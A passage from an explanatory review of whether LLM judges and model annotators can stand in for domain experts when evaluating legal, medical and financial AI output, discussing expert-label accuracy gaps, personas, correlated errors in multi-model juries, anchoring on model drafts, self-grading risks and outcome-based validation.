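| Annotator 3 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

The researchers tried to blind this scoring by shuffling the ratings and paraphrasing the justifications, but paraphrasing hides writing style better than it hides a lack of substance. One annotator's justification complained that a text "seems boring and very uninteresting", and a scorer could easily tell that o3-mini hadn't written it. The scorer also belonged to the team that had designed the judge and probably shared its idea of a good heading. Each average comes from only ten samples.

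The annotators were also a weak baseline for the judge. They earned about $13.70 an hour, and the researchers suspected some of using AI. If they did, the table partly compares one model with another. Even so, the best annotator came close to the judge on summaries. The judge was not fully consistent. When two models proposed the same heading, "The Plan and Its Districts Violate the Equal Protection Clause", it gave one a 4 and the other a 5.

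The study is reasonable evidence that a model judge can do better than badly chosen annotators, but not that it can do better than appellate lawyers. Even the narrower result took someone with legal training to establish. Woo and colleagues then used the judge to remove about 43% of the summary headings, written by practising attorneys, from their dataset as too weak, so any mistake in the judge's standard is now part of the benchmark.

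### Five datasets that experts had labelled

Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, tested replacement more directly. They gave six models the guidelines that experts had followed in labelling five datasets, and had them label 200 items from each. The table shows the best result that any single model achieved:

| Dataset | What the model had to identify | Accuracy | Gap to the expert labels |
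|---|---|---|---|
| REFinD (finance) | How two people, companies or other entities are related | 73.0% | 27.0 points |
| FOMC (finance) | Whether a sentence points to tighter or easier monetary policy, or neither | 74.0% | 26.0 points |
| CUAD (law) | The type of a contract clause | 87.0% | 13.0 points |
| FoDS (law) | The function of a passage in a legal decision | 47.5% | 52.5 points |
| CODA-19 (biomedicine) | The role of a passage in a research abstract, such as background or method | 84.5% | 15.5 points |

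These gaps overstate the difference between a model and a single expert, because the experts' consensus counts as 100% by definition and a new expert working alone would not match it perfectly. Tseng and colleagues recruited no new experts, so the size of that difference is unknown.

More reasoning did not help much. Asking the four conventional models to think step by step lowered their average accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 points. Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did better on some datasets but were never significantly better than the best conventional model with a plain prompt. With only 200 items per dataset, however, a significance test can easily miss a real gain of five points.

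Discussion between models improved accuracy more. Three models labelled each item, and if they disagreed, they labelled it again after reading each other's reasons, for up to two rounds. The models ended in almost perfect agreement on every dataset, but many labels were still wrong. Often one model had started with the right label, but the others did not adopt it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, right or wrong, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs more readily, but not always for the better.

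All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones would probably do better. Comparisons from 2026 are more favourable to models, but they use different material, so they can't show how far these five gaps have closed. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), Gemini scored higher against the established labels than four of the nine original labellers, but lagged on passages about what data a company itself collects. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) found that a model labelled evaluative language better than linguists in training and about as well as a senior researcher, but still recommends rechecking models for every new task.

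### Expert personas and specialised judges

The simplest substitute for an expert is a model told to act like one. Tseng and colleagues told their models to label as experts in the field, and the gaps in the table remained despite this persona. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) tested personas on models that were answering questions rather than grading answers. In medicine, a persona raised the average score slightly, from 4.39 to 4.46, but in finance and law the models scored best without one. Personas consistently made answers look more expert, which could mislead lay annotators. In the study of dietitians and psychologists, a persona brought the model judge only four points closer to the experts overall.

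A developer could instead use a judge with extra training in the field. The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which general models such as Claude and Gemini did better than dedicated medical tools. Those tools answer questions and do not grade, but the German hospital study had a similar result. The medically trained MedGemma caught far fewer serious errors than the best general model. The two models also differ in other ways, so a fair test would compare one model before and after medical training.

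Training a specialised judge model also requires labels. The developer still depends on experts to supply them, unless it uses lay annotators or other models, whose mistakes the judge model may learn. The judge model can also be wrong about laws that have changed since its training data was labelled.

### Juries of several models

Taking the majority verdict of several models works only if the models make different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from a general benchmark. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. At that level, when one model is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with about 8% if their errors were independent. The majority was right on 93.3% of pairs, hardly better than a single model. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the majority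 was right 68% of the time, below the individual models' average of 71%.

Adding more models of the same kind does not solve this. As a jury grows, the formula for effective votes approaches

maximum effective votes = 1 / average correlation between errors

With a correlation of 0.56 between judges, an unlimited number of them would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent judges. For Kohli's nine judges, the limit was about 2.6, and on one dataset the best single judge scored 84.2% while the whole panel scored 77.7%. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy recovered little of the loss, even when the method used the right answers.

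Mixing different kinds of model helps somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a jury of six leading ones, its effective votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8 and its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, although the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. Three leading models without the small ones were still more accurate, at 93.3%.

These experiments used general material, so the correlations may differ in law, medicine or finance. A jury can still help a developer choose what experts should read, since a split vote often marks a difficult case. But the vote doesn't reveal a mistake that all the models make. *JuryProbe* (2026) therefore proposes checking a jury's riskier approvals against source documents, even when the models agree.

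### Labels drafted by a model and corrected by an expert

Experts can usually correct a draft faster than they can write one from nothing, and their edits can improve it. In HealthBench tests, doctors improved answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models by editing them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. By April 2025, unedited answers from newer models were outscoring doctors.

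Experts who review a model's suggested labels may anchor on them, meaning they stay close to the suggestion. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found anchoring in crowd workers who saw a model's suggested labels for a subjective task, but leaves open whether domain experts would anchor less. Experts have more knowledge to help them reject a bad suggestion, but a busy physician who has just read 50 good drafts may not check the next one carefully.

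Anchoring is especially harmful when the drafts come from the judge that the labels are meant to test. Suppose the judge catches 70 of 100 harmful answers, and experts working alone would catch all 100. If the experts are swayed by the judge's drafts and pass 15 of the 30 answers it missed, they will label only 85 answers as harmful. The judge's sensitivity will then appear to be 70/85, or 82%, instead of 70%.

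Developers can prevent this by having experts record their own judgments before they see the model's. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* worked in this order and could still use the model's labels afterwards to find things they had overlooked. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) sends experts the cases on which models disagree but hides the models' predictions. Drafted rubrics need the same care, because an expert who reads a list of sensible criteria may not notice that one is missing. Writing down the main points before opening the draft would take an expert only a few minutes.

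### Whether a developer could know without experts

Even if a model judge is as accurate as an expert, its verdicts alone can't prove it. Suppose a medical chatbot and its judge run on the same model, and the judge approves 950 of 1,000 answers. The judge could give these same verdicts if it were as accurate as any physician and all 950 answers were good, or if 40 of them gave an outdated dose that the model had learned in training and the judge therefore missed the mistake.

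In their review of 134 medical studies, Li and colleagues warn that a judge may give high marks to errors that models from its own family tend to miss. They also cite work on diagnosis codes in which judges confused chronic conditions with newly inferred ones, which made the tested models look better than they were.

The evidence that models outperform doctors also relies on models grading themselves. GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench answers on which it beat the doctors, and GPT-5.4 graded HealthBench Professional, on which it came first. Physicians' rubrics limit the problem because the judge has to check specific points, but the model and its judge could both miss an error that no criterion mentions.

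An expert can therefore be useful in validation even if the judge is more accurate. Suppose a judge is right on 950 of 1,000 answers and wrong on 50. An expert who is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the judge's, will disagree with the judge on 45 of those 50. A second model that is right 95% of the time, with errors correlated at 0.56 as in the jury above, will disagree on about 21. The expert will also wrongly dispute 95 correct verdicts, compared with about 21 for the model, so someone has to review the disagreements to find the judge's mistakes.

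Experts' errors are not fully independent of a model's, since models learn from what professionals write and can pick up the profession's mistakes.

Planting known errors can replace some expert labels. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserts eight types of clinical error into the actions of an AI agent that works with patient records. LLM judges grade the original and altered versions, and the study counts only the flags that the planted error caused. Nobody has to label the altered version, because the researchers already know what is wrong with it. However, someone has to decide which errors would matter to a patient. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), GPT-5.6 checks that each planted error could change a diagnosis or treatment, and clinicians review the results. These tests also cover only errors someone thought to plant.

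### Patient outcomes, court rulings and audited accounts

Events can also show whether advice was right, even when the experts were wrong. An expert who followed the American advice on peanuts from 2000 would have failed an answer that recommended giving them early to infants at high risk of peanut allergy. A British trial later assigned 640 high-risk infants to eat peanuts or avoid them. By the age of five, about 3% of those who ate peanuts were allergic, compared with 17% of those who avoided them. The results came out in 2015 and settled only this one question.

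Most harm from a chatbot would be much harder to detect. If bad answers raised the share of users who are hospitalized from 1.0% to 1.1%, a trial would need more than 160,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Records of ordinary use are cheaper than a trial but harder to interpret, because patients may ignore the advice, see a doctor as well, or have been sicker to begin with.

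Researchers often don't measure outcomes. According to International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026), Microsoft's system was right in 83% of complex cases, and doctors who could use references were right in 36%. This comparison measured diagnostic accuracy, not whether patients recovered, and it took place in a controlled simulation, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). Microsoft is preparing a study at a Boston hospital.

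Courts rule on only a small share of legal advice, because most disputes settle and most contract clauses never cause a dispute. When a case reaches judgment, the ruling may come years after the advice, and the client may have lost for an unrelated reason, such as an unconvincing witness. Rulings are still useful as reference answers for the issues they decide, as in the Korean benchmark LEGIT.

Auditors usually examine accounts once a year. They test a sample of transactions and look for errors large enough to matter to investors, so they could miss a small mistake by an accounting assistant. Audited accounts also can't show whether an investment suited a client, and returns are a poor guide because a reckless investment can pay off.

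These checks still rely on some professional judgment, since a physician records the diagnosis, a judge decides the case and an auditor signs the accounts. But because nobody made these judgments for the evaluation, they are less likely to share the automated evaluator's mistakes.

### Who answers for the standard

Even if a model could label perfectly by a given standard, someone would still have to choose the standard. The Thai bar examiners disagreed about whether a right conclusion without the decisive rule deserves 7 points or 2, and more accurate labelling can't settle that. A law firm or hospital has to choose a standard and defend it to clients, patients or a regulator.

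Some developers of automated annotation accept this limit. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) presents a system in which several models label data together, and says it should not replace human experts in medicine, finance or law. This is an ethical position that the paper does not test. *Thomson* (2026) describes a procedure for collecting expert labels that will feed an LLM judge. The developers first check the guidelines for gaps, then have experts apply them to a varied batch with many difficult cases. If two experts can't agree, a neutral third expert decides.

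An expert can be accountable for an evaluation without labelling thousands of answers. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) proposes that experts specify what counts as evidence, models check each other's repeated extractions, and researchers resolve the disputed cases. In a medical or legal application, the responsible expert would also need to read a random sample of the undisputed verdicts and have the authority to change the rubric or stop using the model judge.
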